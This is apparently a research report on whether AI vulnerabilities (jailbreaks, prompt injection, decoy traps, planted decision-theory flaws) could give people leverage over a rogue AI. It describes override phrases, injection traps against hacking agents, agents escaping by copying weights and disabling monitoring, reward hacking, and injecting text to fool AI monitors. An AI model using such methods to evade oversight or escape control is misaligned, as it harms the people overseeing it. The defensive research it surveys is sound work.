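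### What patches remove and what they leave

The exact inputs used in an attack tend to stop working over time. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published jailbreaks they used, rather than copying them word for word, because they expected companies to have blocked the well-known wordings. They suggest that the underlying techniques do carry over to new models.

Some attack wordings keep working for a long time. Williams-King and colleagues describe a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the phrase, because people joked about it on social media during that time. The company eventually stopped the phrase from working, but other attacks that exploit the same confusion between developers' and users' instructions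 continued to work.

Defences can also improve unevenly from one version of a model to the next. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

Human leverage over a model depends heavily on where it runs. On the developer's own servers, staff can add a classifier, block a phrase or ban an account within days. These measures don't protect a model whose weights someone else holds. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers can't patch weights once they are published, and that whoever runs the model can disable the monitoring around it. An agent that escaped by copying its weights to rented servers would likewise leave the developer's classifiers behind, but it would keep any flaws the weights had when they were copied.

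That is the best case for Durability in this research. The classifiers account for much of the recent increase in the difficulty of jailbreaking, and the model underneath is still easier to attack. In the attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, the researchers got past the main model's refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and they describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. A capable escaped agent might repair itself by retraining its weights or by screening its inputs with another model. Retraining needs computing power and some skill, but screening needs much less, and the agent could copy published designs.

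### Model size and thinking time

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how well they resisted attack in a public competition to attack AI agents. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort that companies put into defences appeared to matter far more. Greater capability can even make attacks easier, for example when a model understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

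In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* called for research into *scaling laws* for robustness, meaning regular patterns in how a model's resistance to attack changes with its size or the computing power used on it. The gap between ability and robustness will widen if robustness rises more slowly than ability, and will eventually close if it rises faster.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example. Attackers had steadily more success as they used more computing power, and in all the models studied their gains outpaced those from adversarial training. But the trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run if models became large enough.

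More thinking time seems to help more directly. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave reasoning models more computation before they answered. Many kinds of attack then succeeded less often, and some almost never worked, though there were important exceptions. A rogue system that could decide how long to think might therefore spend longer on a strange message. This would slow it down, but only while it was dealing with the message.

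### What the impossibility theorems prove

Mathematical results seem to imply that language models will always have some weakness. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, where the badly behaved one has a small weight, α. As the model processes a prompt, weight shifts towards whichever component would have been more likely to produce that text.

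Suppose that each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. The odds in favour of the bad component then double with every sentence:

odds after n sentences = α/(1 − α) × 2ⁿ

If α starts at one in a million, 20 sentences bring the odds to about even, and 27 bring them to more than 100 to 1. The result is discouraging for developers because safety training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, cutting α to one in a billion, adds only about ten sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

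The theorem assumes that the model behaves like a mixture of this sort, which a real model might not, and that the bad component remains distinguishable from the good one, sentence after sentence. It also assumes that the attacker has room for a long enough prompt and that nothing outside the model blocks it. If training removed the behaviour entirely, so that α was zero, the theorem would not apply.

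Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), prove that for some language models, no efficient external filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though an attacker can produce the harmful ones easily. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to solve, and on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects. Roughly, the attacker can then hide a request in a form that the model has the resources to unpack and the filter does not.

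This proves only that such models can exist, not that every commercial model is one of them or that filters fail against the attacks people actually use. It also concerns filters outside the model. Anthropic's production version partly fits this description, but its first check reads the main model's internal calculations.

Neither theorem shows that a person facing a particular rogue AI could find the right input in time, just as knowing that a bank account has a password doesn't help a thief guess it. Nasr and colleagues make a similar distinction between problems that are hard in the cryptographic sense, which no available computer can solve, and problems that take a few days on a cluster of graphics processors. A defence could leave thousands of bad inputs and still be good enough if finding one were hard in the cryptographic sense, but today's defences are nowhere near that. The evidence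 that people can find jailbreaks comes from the experiments, and the theorems add little except a reason to doubt that defenders will ever eliminate them all.

### FAR.AI's forecast and the example of cryptography

FAR.AI's forecast of March 2023, mentioned earlier, gave a 20 per cent chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it never would be. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* used the history of cryptography to explain how defenders might eventually win. For a long time, people broke codes about as fast as others invented them, and in the Second World War both sides read many of each other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 lasted until 1999, when its short key allowed it to be broken. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard,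 dates from 2001, and there is still no known practical way to break it.

Cryptographers can double the number of keys an attacker has to try by adding one binary digit to a key, which creates almost no extra work for the user. Developers of language models have no comparable way to make an attack millions of times harder with little extra work. In Ball and colleagues' proof, cryptography helps the attacker.

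Williams-King and colleagues offer a less hopeful comparison, between language models and programs written in older languages such as C. These programs can mix up the data they receive with the instructions they run, and attackers have exploited this for decades. Such memory errors still make up around 70 per cent of reported software vulnerabilities, despite extensive research on defences. The effective approach is to prevent these errors, by checking a program with mathematical proofs or by writing it in a language that rules them out. Language models have much the same problem, because users' text and developers' instructions reach the model as one stream.

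If this comparison is right, jailbreaks could persist through any number of patches and then disappear from new systems once somebody designs a model differently. Older models would stay vulnerable as long as anyone used them. People hoping for leverage would need to know whether a system used the old design or the new one.

The evidence since 2023 is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute broke through the defences of every system it tested, which is consistent with robustness remaining unsolved. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests that defences are improving, at least for biological weapons, and defences also interfere less with ordinary use. FAR.AI worried about a "robustness tax", the loss of ordinary performance that comes with stronger defences. Its example was an image classifier built to resist attack, which reached only 84 per cent accuracy on normal pictures, a level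 that undefended models had reached four years earlier. Anthropic's classifiers refuse 0.05 per cent of traffic, a very small loss by comparison, but they defend only a few subjects.

This evidence is not enough to choose among the three cases, but it weakens the hope that models will become robust simply by becoming more capable. It also makes "never" somewhat less plausible for the few subjects on which developers spend the most, because the forecast required only that nobody could practically cause a catastrophe.

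By that low bar, the writers would have counted robustness as solved even if attackers could temporarily divert most of an AI system's resources, provided that the damage was not permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of ways to attack. A temporary diversion might be all that people need to shut down a rogue AI, so some useful weaknesses could survive even after robustness counted as solved.

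### One try or a hundred

Attackers in these studies usually get as many tries as they like. If an input works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it works at least once is about 63 per cent in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and just over 95 per cent in 299. A company that blocks 99 per cent of attacks can therefore still expect a persistent attacker to get through.

In an emergency, people may get only one try, which would have a 1 per cent chance of working. A failed attempt could also warn the system, which might block the sender or move elsewhere. Companies already ban accounts that send too many suspicious requests, and a rogue AI could do the same.

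The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but often they won't be. If an input always works on one model in a hundred and never on the rest, sending it 100 times to the same model still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success.

People could improve their chances by practising first on a copy of the system. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries to find an input that worked, but that input also worked on questions that had not been used in the search. Someone with a copy of a rogue AI's weights could run the same kind of search where the AI couldn't observe it, then send only the finished input. This would work only if the copy still matched the original and the original still read messages from outside.

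Even a successful jailbreak has the wrong effect for most emergencies, because it makes a model do more than its developer allows, and people facing a rogue AI usually want it to do less. Some jailbreaks do impair a model as a side effect. When Cunningham and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 answer hard science questions under two kinds of disguise that attackers use, its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. But the model kept running and still answered many questions correctly, and a disguise affects only the conversation in which someone uses it.

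Text that triggers an output classifier stops a model's answer, but only if the classifier is running. That normally means the model is on servers its developer controls and could switch off anyway. On an escaped copy, a jailbreak might remove the model's remaining reluctance to do harm without reducing its ability to act.

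## Prompt injection as a weakness that defenders and attackers share

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows the text as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for any agent that summarises it to send its user's files to a stranger. Injection has two advantages over a jailbreak for someone facing a rogue AI. It can make an agent drop its task, and nobody has to message the agent, because it comes across the text while it works.

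Prompt injection is useful to anyone who controls something an agent will read. A hospital could use it against an agent breaking into its network, and a criminal could use it against the hospital's own agents. This makes it a good test of both Effect and Net benefit.

### How text becomes an instruction

A language model processes text as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes how this sequence starts with the developer's instructions and continues with the user's prompts and the model's own answers. In an agent, tool outputs, such as the contents of a file, go into the same sequence. Training can make a model give some parts more weight than others, but its response to each passage still depends on the passage's content and apparent source, so a well-written passage can mislead it.

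An agent can't ignore everything that looks like an instruction, because it has to act on what it finds. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a loop in which an attacking agent plans a step, carries it out, reads the response and adjusts its plan. If a server replies that a service has moved to another address, a useful agent will go there. Whoever runs the server therefore has some influence over what the agent does next.

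Pasquini and colleagues distinguish *direct* injection, where someone types the text into the system, from *indirect* injection, where someone places it in a page, file or database that the system will read later. Indirect injection can work against an agent whose location and owner are unknown, but only if the agent reads a source that someone has prepared. It would not reach an escaped agent that copied itself between rented servers and read nothing from outside.

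### Mantis

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called Mantis that exploits this flaw. It protects a computer even when its owner doesn't know which model is attacking or which of the computer's flaws it might use. Mantis adds *decoys*, fake services that look easy to break into, such as a file server that lets anybody log in. (Security specialists call a decoy that attracts and records intruders a *honeypot*.) Honest visitors have little reason to break into a decoy, so Mantis treats a break-in as a sign of an attack. It then adds an injection to the decoy's reply, formatted so that a person won't see it on the screen. The researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress with an attack, which is another reason to wait for the break-in.

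The passive version of the injection sends the agent into a *tarpit*, a fake file system that creates new folders for as long as the agent keeps opening them. The active version gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is running on.

The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available attacking agents on three practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with some extra runs on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. An agent succeeded if it found a secret string within 30 rounds. Mantis succeeded if the agent failed to find the string and was also caught in the trap. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs. In 450 runs with Mantis, the agents succeeded in less than 3 per cent and Mantis in about 95 per cent.

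The practice machines were very easy to break into, so the agents could quickly find the real flaw instead of the decoy, which made the test harder for Mantis. On two more difficult machines, the best agent failed in all five attempts even without Mantis, so a successful defence there would have been little evidence that Mantis works.

Once inside the tarpit, the agents never tried to turn back, even when each level contained thousands of folders, which a person would have found absurd. Continuing also made the attack more expensive, since model providers charge by the amount of text. The test ended after 30 rounds, so it shows a long delay but not that the agents would have stayed forever.

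These results come from 2024 models, and the attackers knew nothing about Mantis. Pasquini and colleagues expected that attackers who learned about it would tell their agents to avoid known decoys or filter out Mantis's stock phrases. An attacker could also run the agent in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment, so that taking over the machine would give the defender very little. Hacking back raises legal and ethical problems too. The researchers thought Mantis's main benefit might be forcing attackers to put people back in charge of their agents, which would make attacks slower and more expensive. A rogue AI would have no people to fall back on, but it could use a second model to check what the first one reads.

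### Traps that contain no instructions

Most of the traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* mislead the agent with false information. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe 15 techniques, only one of which requires prompt injection. Some plant a false version number so that the agent tries the wrong attack. Others leave clues that lead in a circle, or a fake password whose use reveals whether a person or a model copied it.

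The researchers put 249 planted messages into 17 kinds of material, such as log files and web pages, and showed this material to three attacking agents running on four models from 2024. The techniques succeeded 55 to 68 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. For many techniques, success meant only that the false information had entered the agent's notes, which does not necessarily stop an attack.

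A fuller test used 11 practice machines, each with ten planted items. An agent called PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, tried to break into each machine three times and failed every time. But it had also failed to break into four of the machines when they had no defence, so only the other seven are evidence for the defence's reported success rate of 100 per cent.

Adding prompt injection to the traps generally made them less effective, because the models, or the services that ran them, sometimes detected the manipulation and so exposed the trap. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded that injection might not be a reliable long-term strategy. They expected misinformation to remain effective for longer, because an agent cannot easily check everything it reads.

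### Tests on newer models

They were right about injection but too optimistic about fixed misinformation. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 fixed traps of the kinds used in the two earlier studies, including prompt injections. The attacker was again PentestGPT, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Its targets were 15 web applications with known flaws. It had three tries at each of the 60 combinations of model and target, with up to 200 actions per try.

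| Defence | Targets exploited, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 fixed traps | 29 |
| Cowrie, a fake system with prepared responses | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, which writes its responses with a language model | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The fixed traps did not change the number of successful attacks by any of the four models. The agents ignored six of the traps, including the prompt injections, because these were unrelated to what the agents were investigating. They gave up on five more after one or two checks and worked around the other two.

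AgentSnare lures an AI agent into a fake operating system. When the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. Ordinary software records every invented detail, so a password found in one file will still work later. About half of the agents' actions took place in the fake system. The agents claimed to have completed their task 724 times, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the fake system.

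AgentSnare diverts attackers but doesn't fix the application's flaws. The agents kept sending some of their actions to the real application, so some agents might have got through if they had been allowed more than 200 actions. That limit is a reasonable stand-in for what a criminal would pay for, but an agent running on stolen computers might have no such limit.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes another research team's decoy, which did much less well. This decoy also adapts to the agent. When the agent seems committed, the decoy asks for its API key, the password that gives the agent access to its model. The team tested the decoy against eight popular attacking agents, each with two models and three runs per model. Attacks on the real target succeeded in 96 per cent of runs without a defence and in 79 per cent with AgentTrap. The decoy obtained the key in nine of 48 runs.

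All nine keys came from two of the agents, both running on DeepSeek's V4 models. Attacks by those two agents succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without AgentTrap and in five of 12 with it. For the other six agents, successes fell from 35 of 36 to 33 of 36. The weaker DeepSeek model disclosed its key in all six of its runs with the two agents, and the stronger one in three of six. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 18 runs, and their traces describe the request as an attempt to steal a password. Another agent, Strix, runs its tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so it could not have disclosed the key even if the decoy had worked on its model.

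Three runs per combination are too few to conclude much about any one agent. The targets may also partly explain the difference between the AgentSnare and AgentTrap results. In the AgentTrap test, nearly every undefended attack succeeded, so the agents had a real flaw that was easy to find, while in the AgentSnare test only about half of the combinations ever led to a successful attack.

Attackers that expect decoys can avoid many of them. *Rouxii* (2026) presents an attacking agent equipped to recognise honeypots. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), this agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt included specific clues, and 19 per cent of the time without them. An agent that suspects a honeypot can also leave, and Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, found that attacking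 agents could then use their limited budget on other machines.

AgentSnare did better against this kind of attacker than the open-source honeypots did. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran the Rouxii agent on GPT-5.4, and it exploited none of the 15 applications when AgentSnare defended them, compared with three when there was no defence. The warned agent was more careful about claiming success, though, as 78 per cent of its claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 97 per cent for the unwarned agent.

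Mantis's 2024 advantage has therefore mostly gone, at least for text that a defender plants once and leaves in place. Defenders can still mislead some newer models with a false environment that stays consistent and adapts to the attacker, but this requires constantly running and updating software. This fits the weaker kind of Durability, in which new flaws replace old ones.

### What a defender gets from a working trap

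A tarpit or a decoy delays one run of one agent. The agent's operator can start another run somewhere else, and a rogue AI with several copies could do the same. Taking over the machine the agent runs on would do more, but a sandbox prevents that.

Traps may be more useful for alerting people to an attack. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that AI attackers exist outside research tests. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a honeypot that Reworr and Volkov put on the open internet to find them. The honeypot uses prompt injections and also measures how quickly a visitor responds, which helps to tell an AI agent from a person.

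*Optional Traps* avoids prompt injection so that its defence does not depend on the habits of a particular model. It plants ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, and links their alarm to a system that can cut off the access of whoever triggers it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly lures attackers into an isolated copy of the service. In both cases, the defender uses the agent's mistake only as a signal to act, and stops the attacker by controlling access to the defender's own systems.

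A captured API key might be more useful to defenders, because the company that issued it could presumably trace the account and close it. This would work against a criminal who rents a model from a developer, but an escaped agent running a copy of its own weights might not need an API key.

### The same flaw in agents that people rely on

The agents in the AgentTrap experiment are tools for *penetration testing*, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. A criminal who owned a website could set much the same trap for an honest tester and get the tester's key. CAI, one of the two agents that gave up their keys, instructs its model to check responses for malicious content. Wang, Yu and Sun report that it complied anyway because the request looked like a normal part of the task. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) traces how prompt injection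 has developed into a way of delivering malware in several stages.

In 2026 tests, prompt injection succeeded at very different rates depending on the model and how hard the attacker tried. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tested nine models with seven defences against indirect injection. Even the most resistant model, Qwen3-14B, followed the planted text in 82 per cent of cases. The defences helped little, and some made things worse.

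In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker that kept revising its text failed in all 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a leading model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, it needed at most 50 attempts to find text that reliably got past the strongest single defence written into the model's prompt. However, the attacker in the Sonnet 5 test used GPT-4.1-mini to write its revisions, so Sonnet 5 was tested against a fairly weak attacker.

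Stronger attackers still succeed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of agents that shared notes as they searched for injections, and some of the injections they found worked against even the most robust leading models. More capable models also collaborated better in these groups, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

Protection outside the model seems more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct injections meant to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. A filter that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Like the sandbox around Strix, such a filter works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

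These results make prompt injection seem less useful against a rogue AI. The models that are easiest to redirect tend to be weaker, while a rogue AI capable of serious harm would probably run on a strong one. Weaker models are also cheaper, which gives companies a reason to use them for everyday tasks such as sorting email, so the flaw could last longest in the systems people most want to protect.

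Criminals also have the advantage of being able to target many agents. If an injection works on only one agent in a thousand, a criminal who gets it in front of 100,000 agents will still redirect about 100 of them, and it may not matter which ones. People trying to stop a particular rogue agent need an injection that works on that agent.

Companies have one advantage, because they can limit what their own agents can do. If an agent needs a person's approval to make a payment, an injection alone can't make it send money to a thief. A rogue agent has no owner to set such limits, so a successful injection could divert it further from its goal.

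### AI overseers that the system can fool

Developers also use AI models to train and check other AI models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the models that do this *helpers*, and calls the system they train or check the *main system*. One common helper is a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings to score the main system's answers during training.

If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of nonsense, training will push the main system to produce that nonsense. This can happen even if the main system has no plans of its own, because training favours whatever scores well. FAR.AI points out that reward models for language do give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to stop the main system from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

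People can correct a reward model during training if they notice the problem, but they can be fooled too. In one case, training produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object, and the human judges accepted it.

The main system may not need to be very advanced to exploit a helper. To find the strategy that beats KataGo, researchers trained a second program to play against it. That program started with random weights and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3 per cent of the training KataGo received. Against a version that KataGo's developers had strengthened, it needed about 6 per cent.

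The danger depends on how much the main system gains by fooling the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when the helper provides the score used in training, and as low to medium when a tool only inspects the finished system, because the system isn't trained against that tool. Tools that inspect the system's weights have a further advantage, since the system has at most indirect control over its weights. But if a very expensive system fails a check, the company will probably adjust the training and test again rather than discard it, and each new test gives the system another chance to pass by exploiting a flaw in the check.

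Disconnecting the main system from the internet doesn't solve this, because a helper has to interact with the main system to do its job. Developers can at least restrict what the main system learns about its helpers.

Prompt injection could worsen the problem when the helper is a language model. The AI monitor at OpenAI reads what the company's agents write, so an agent could in principle include text meant to mislead the monitor. If a system with harmful goals passed its checks this way, the same kind of flaw that people hoped to use against a rogue AI would have helped create one.

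### Publishing a weakness or keeping it secret

Someone who finds an injection that works on a leading model has to decide whether to publish it. If they do, the developer will try to fix the model, and the injection may no longer work against a rogue AI. If they keep it secret, everyone who relies on the model stays exposed to criminals who find the same flaw.

The Mantis team and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues both published their tools. Within two years, fixed traps like theirs no longer made a difference in the AgentSnare test. Publication may have contributed, but it probably isn't the main reason. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injections in general, and they have good reason to, for their customers' sake. A secret injection might well have stopped working too. Its owner would have to test it on each new model to find out, and testing it on a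 developer's servers would reveal it to the developer.

The harm from publishing a trap seems to depend on how much detail the attacker gets. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the attacking agent relevant passages from their paper, their traps still worked 78 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent. A filter they trained on 2,000 examples cut the traps' success to 5 per cent, but it also rejected 66 per cent of harmless material, which would leave an agent with little information to work from.

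The agent in *Rouxii*, however, got much better at recognising honeypots when its prompt included specific clues about them. Knowing the exact signs of a particular honeypot usually lets an agent avoid it, but a general idea of how traps work may not protect it from a new version.

Telling attackers that traps exist might even help the defender. *Rouxii* cites an experiment with 130 professional security testers, where those who knew there might be decoys made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake. It is unclear whether AI agents would react the same way.

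Defenders can therefore publish how their decoys work in general while keeping the details private and changing them often. This approach doesn't help with a flaw in the model itself, because the model's users need that flaw fixed.

Deciding whether to repair the flaw would be easier after an escape. An escaped copy keeps its flaws, so the developer could repair the version its customers use and still exploit the flaw in the rogue agent, as long as it didn't announce the repair in a way that warned the agent. Before an escape, every copy has the flaw and nobody knows whether they will ever need to exploit it, so the case for repairing it is strong.

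### Whether a well-meaning system is dangerous if others can exploit it

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a well-meaning, or *aligned*, system would not necessarily be dangerous just because someone could exploit it, especially if the system could improve itself and repair the flaw.

The reply is reasonable for a system that nobody is trying to exploit, or one that can't do much damage, but much less convincing for a powerful system with enemies. The same post considers what would happen if nobody ever solved robustness. A very capable system would be an attractive target for hostile states, which might have their own AI systems to help, and possibly for a misaligned AI already in use. Good intentions would not be enough if one of these attackers could trick the system into acting against people's interests. CAI is a small example, since it gave away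 its operator's key without having any harmful goal.

Researchers at FAR.AI suggest that fear of retaliation might discourage such attacks, as it does between countries with nuclear weapons. But it is often hard to tell who is behind an attack on a computer system, and far more people can carry one out than can launch a nuclear weapon. The researchers also consider an agreement in which AI systems change themselves so that they can't attack one another, although it might be hard to verify that each system had done so.

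If an aligned system can find and fix its own flaws, a misaligned system of similar ability can presumably do the same, and people would lose the weakness they hoped to use as leverage. If neither system can, people keep that leverage, but criminals and hostile states can exploit the same weakness in the systems people depend on.

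## Weaknesses planted on purpose

People have to find a jailbreak or a blind spot before they can use it, and the developer may fix it first. Developers could skip the search by planting a weakness in a system while they still control its training. A *planted weakness* would help most with Access, because the developers would know what triggers it and could test it before release. But it would have to persist in a system that might try to remove it.

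### The Achilles Heel hypothesis

The fullest case for planting comes from Casper, who named his idea after the Greek hero whose only weak spot was his heel. An *Achilles Heel*, in his sense, is a flaw in how a system makes decisions that meets four conditions:

1. **Implantability:** Developers can introduce it through design or training.
2. **Stability:** It stays in the system over time.
3. **Impairment:** It makes the system fail in certain rare situations.
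4. **Subtlety:** It does little or no harm to the system's performance in ordinary situations.

If his hypothesis is right that even a superintelligent agent can stably have such a flaw, customers could have a system that works well while its makers keep a way to make it fail.

Casper argues for the hypothesis but built no system to test it. He surveys nine candidate flaws, many based on paradoxes that philosophers still dispute. He says the hypothesis would be refuted if builders could rarely or never give such flaws to systems of human ability or above. That is hard to establish before such systems exist, and a few failed attempts would not be enough. KataGo's flaw doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true either, because nobody planted it and it concerns positions on a Go board.

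### A money pump

Several of the nine flaws come from a dispute about how an agent should compare its options. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice can cause. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* considers what its choice indicates. Taking only one box is a good sign that the million is there, so it does that.

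Casper describes a game in which the causal agent does worse than miss a prize. The predictor puts −$1 (a debt of a dollar) in the box that it expects the agent to take, and $3 in the other. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the predictor having expected box A. It then values the boxes as follows:

value of A = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 4p

value of B = p × 3 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 4p − 1

The two values always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more. If p is 0.9, for example, A looks worth −$0.60 and B looks worth $2.60, so the agent takes B. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and put the debt in B. The agent loses $1 in every round in which it reasons this way. On the evidential view, its mistake is to ignore what its choice reveals about the prediction.

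The game is based on a scenario in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes or walk away. The seller has put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The box he buys therefore contains 75 cents on average, for an average loss of 25 cents. A causal decision theorist buys anyway, because he knows that at least one box always contains money. He must therefore think at least one of them is 50 per cent or more likely to be full, and so worth at least $1.50.

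Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above the 50 per cent the seller would get by guessing at random is enough, if she adjusts the prize. A seller who is right 60 per cent of the time could offer $2.40 instead of $3. The buyer would still think one box was worth at least $1.20, but the box he bought would be worth 96 cents on average. People are often this predictable. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost by October 2020, over about 2.2 million rounds.

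A second step makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer looks at Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would, expects it to cost him 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents to avoid it. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

This reasoning also shows that Casper's game traps a causal agent only if the agent faces the boxes before it has had a free chance to leave. If the agent had to decide in advance whether to play, and could refuse for free, it would foresee its loss and refuse.

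### How a causal agent might escape

Decision theorists have several replies, and each describes an agent that would be harder to exploit. In the simplest, the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, which would earn him 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a seller who can see him toss the coin could empty both boxes. They add that some agents can't be unpredictable. If the buyer is a computer program that makes no random choices, and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

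The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument uses a poor version of causal decision theory. He prefers one in which the agent takes account of its own leanings while it deliberates. As it leans towards a box, it grows more confident that this box is empty and leans back, so it never settles on buying either one. If the predictor can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average. If the predictor can, no choice is stable, though Schwarz thinks not buying is intuitively better than buying.

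An agent could also avoid the trap by disliking risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) discusses a similar puzzle in which the agent can take a safe $40 or one of two boxes, and a predictor has divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate it. He shows that a sufficiently cautious causal agent can take the $40. Given the risk attitude in his example, a box that seemed 50 per cent likely to be full would also look like a bad purchase in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game. But an agent who was confident of buying neither box would have to believe that both were probably full, and would then want to buy one.

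Oesterheld and Conitzer call their scenario a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory. Spencer writes in *An argument against causal decision theory* that counterexamples have not moved most of the theory's defenders, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still finds no consensus. Someone who wants to exploit an agent doesn't need to know whether the theory is right, only how the agent actually chooses. An agent that follows the theory in its plainest form and can't randomise can be reliably exploited, unlike one that deliberates as Schwarz recommends.

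### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Another flaw concerns what an agent infers from being awake. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a potion that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

*Halfers* think she should then give heads a probability of one half, because the coin is fair and she was sure to wake up either way. *Thirders* think she should give it one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Casper sets out two bets that a halfer who uses causal decision theory will accept.

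| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Bet offered at each awakening | +$11 | −$9 |
| Total | −13 + 11 = −$2 | 16 − 9 − 9 = −$2 |

On Sunday the first bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she gives heads and tails equal chances and values the second bet at $1, so she takes that too. If the coin lands tails, she wakes twice and takes the second bet both times. She loses $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

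An evidential halfer would refuse the second bet because she would realise that if she accepts on one awakening she will accept on both, so tails would cost her $18. A causal thirder would refuse it too, since she would value it at about −$2.33. But switching theories only makes an agent vulnerable to different bets. Casper describes another pair of bets, which Conitzer devised for a version with coloured rooms, that costs an evidential agent $2 whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

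### Getting the flaw in and setting the trap

Casper suggests that the feedback an agent gets in training could steer it towards one theory or the other. An agent that plays Newcomb's game many times and learns only from its winnings will find that taking one box pays better. If it also compares each result with what the other choice would have paid, taking both boxes will always look $1,000 better, and it will learn to act like a causal decision theorist. Practice problems could also produce the halfer's view if they reward the agent once per experiment for guessing the coin correctly. Rewarding it at every awakening encourages thirder odds instead.

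Casper did not train an agent in either way, and such training might not generalise as developers intend. A model could learn to give halfer answers to questions that mention a coin and a sleeping woman, but reason differently about everything else. He accepts that a capable system may not follow any single theory consistently, and advises testing for a flaw rather than assuming it exists.

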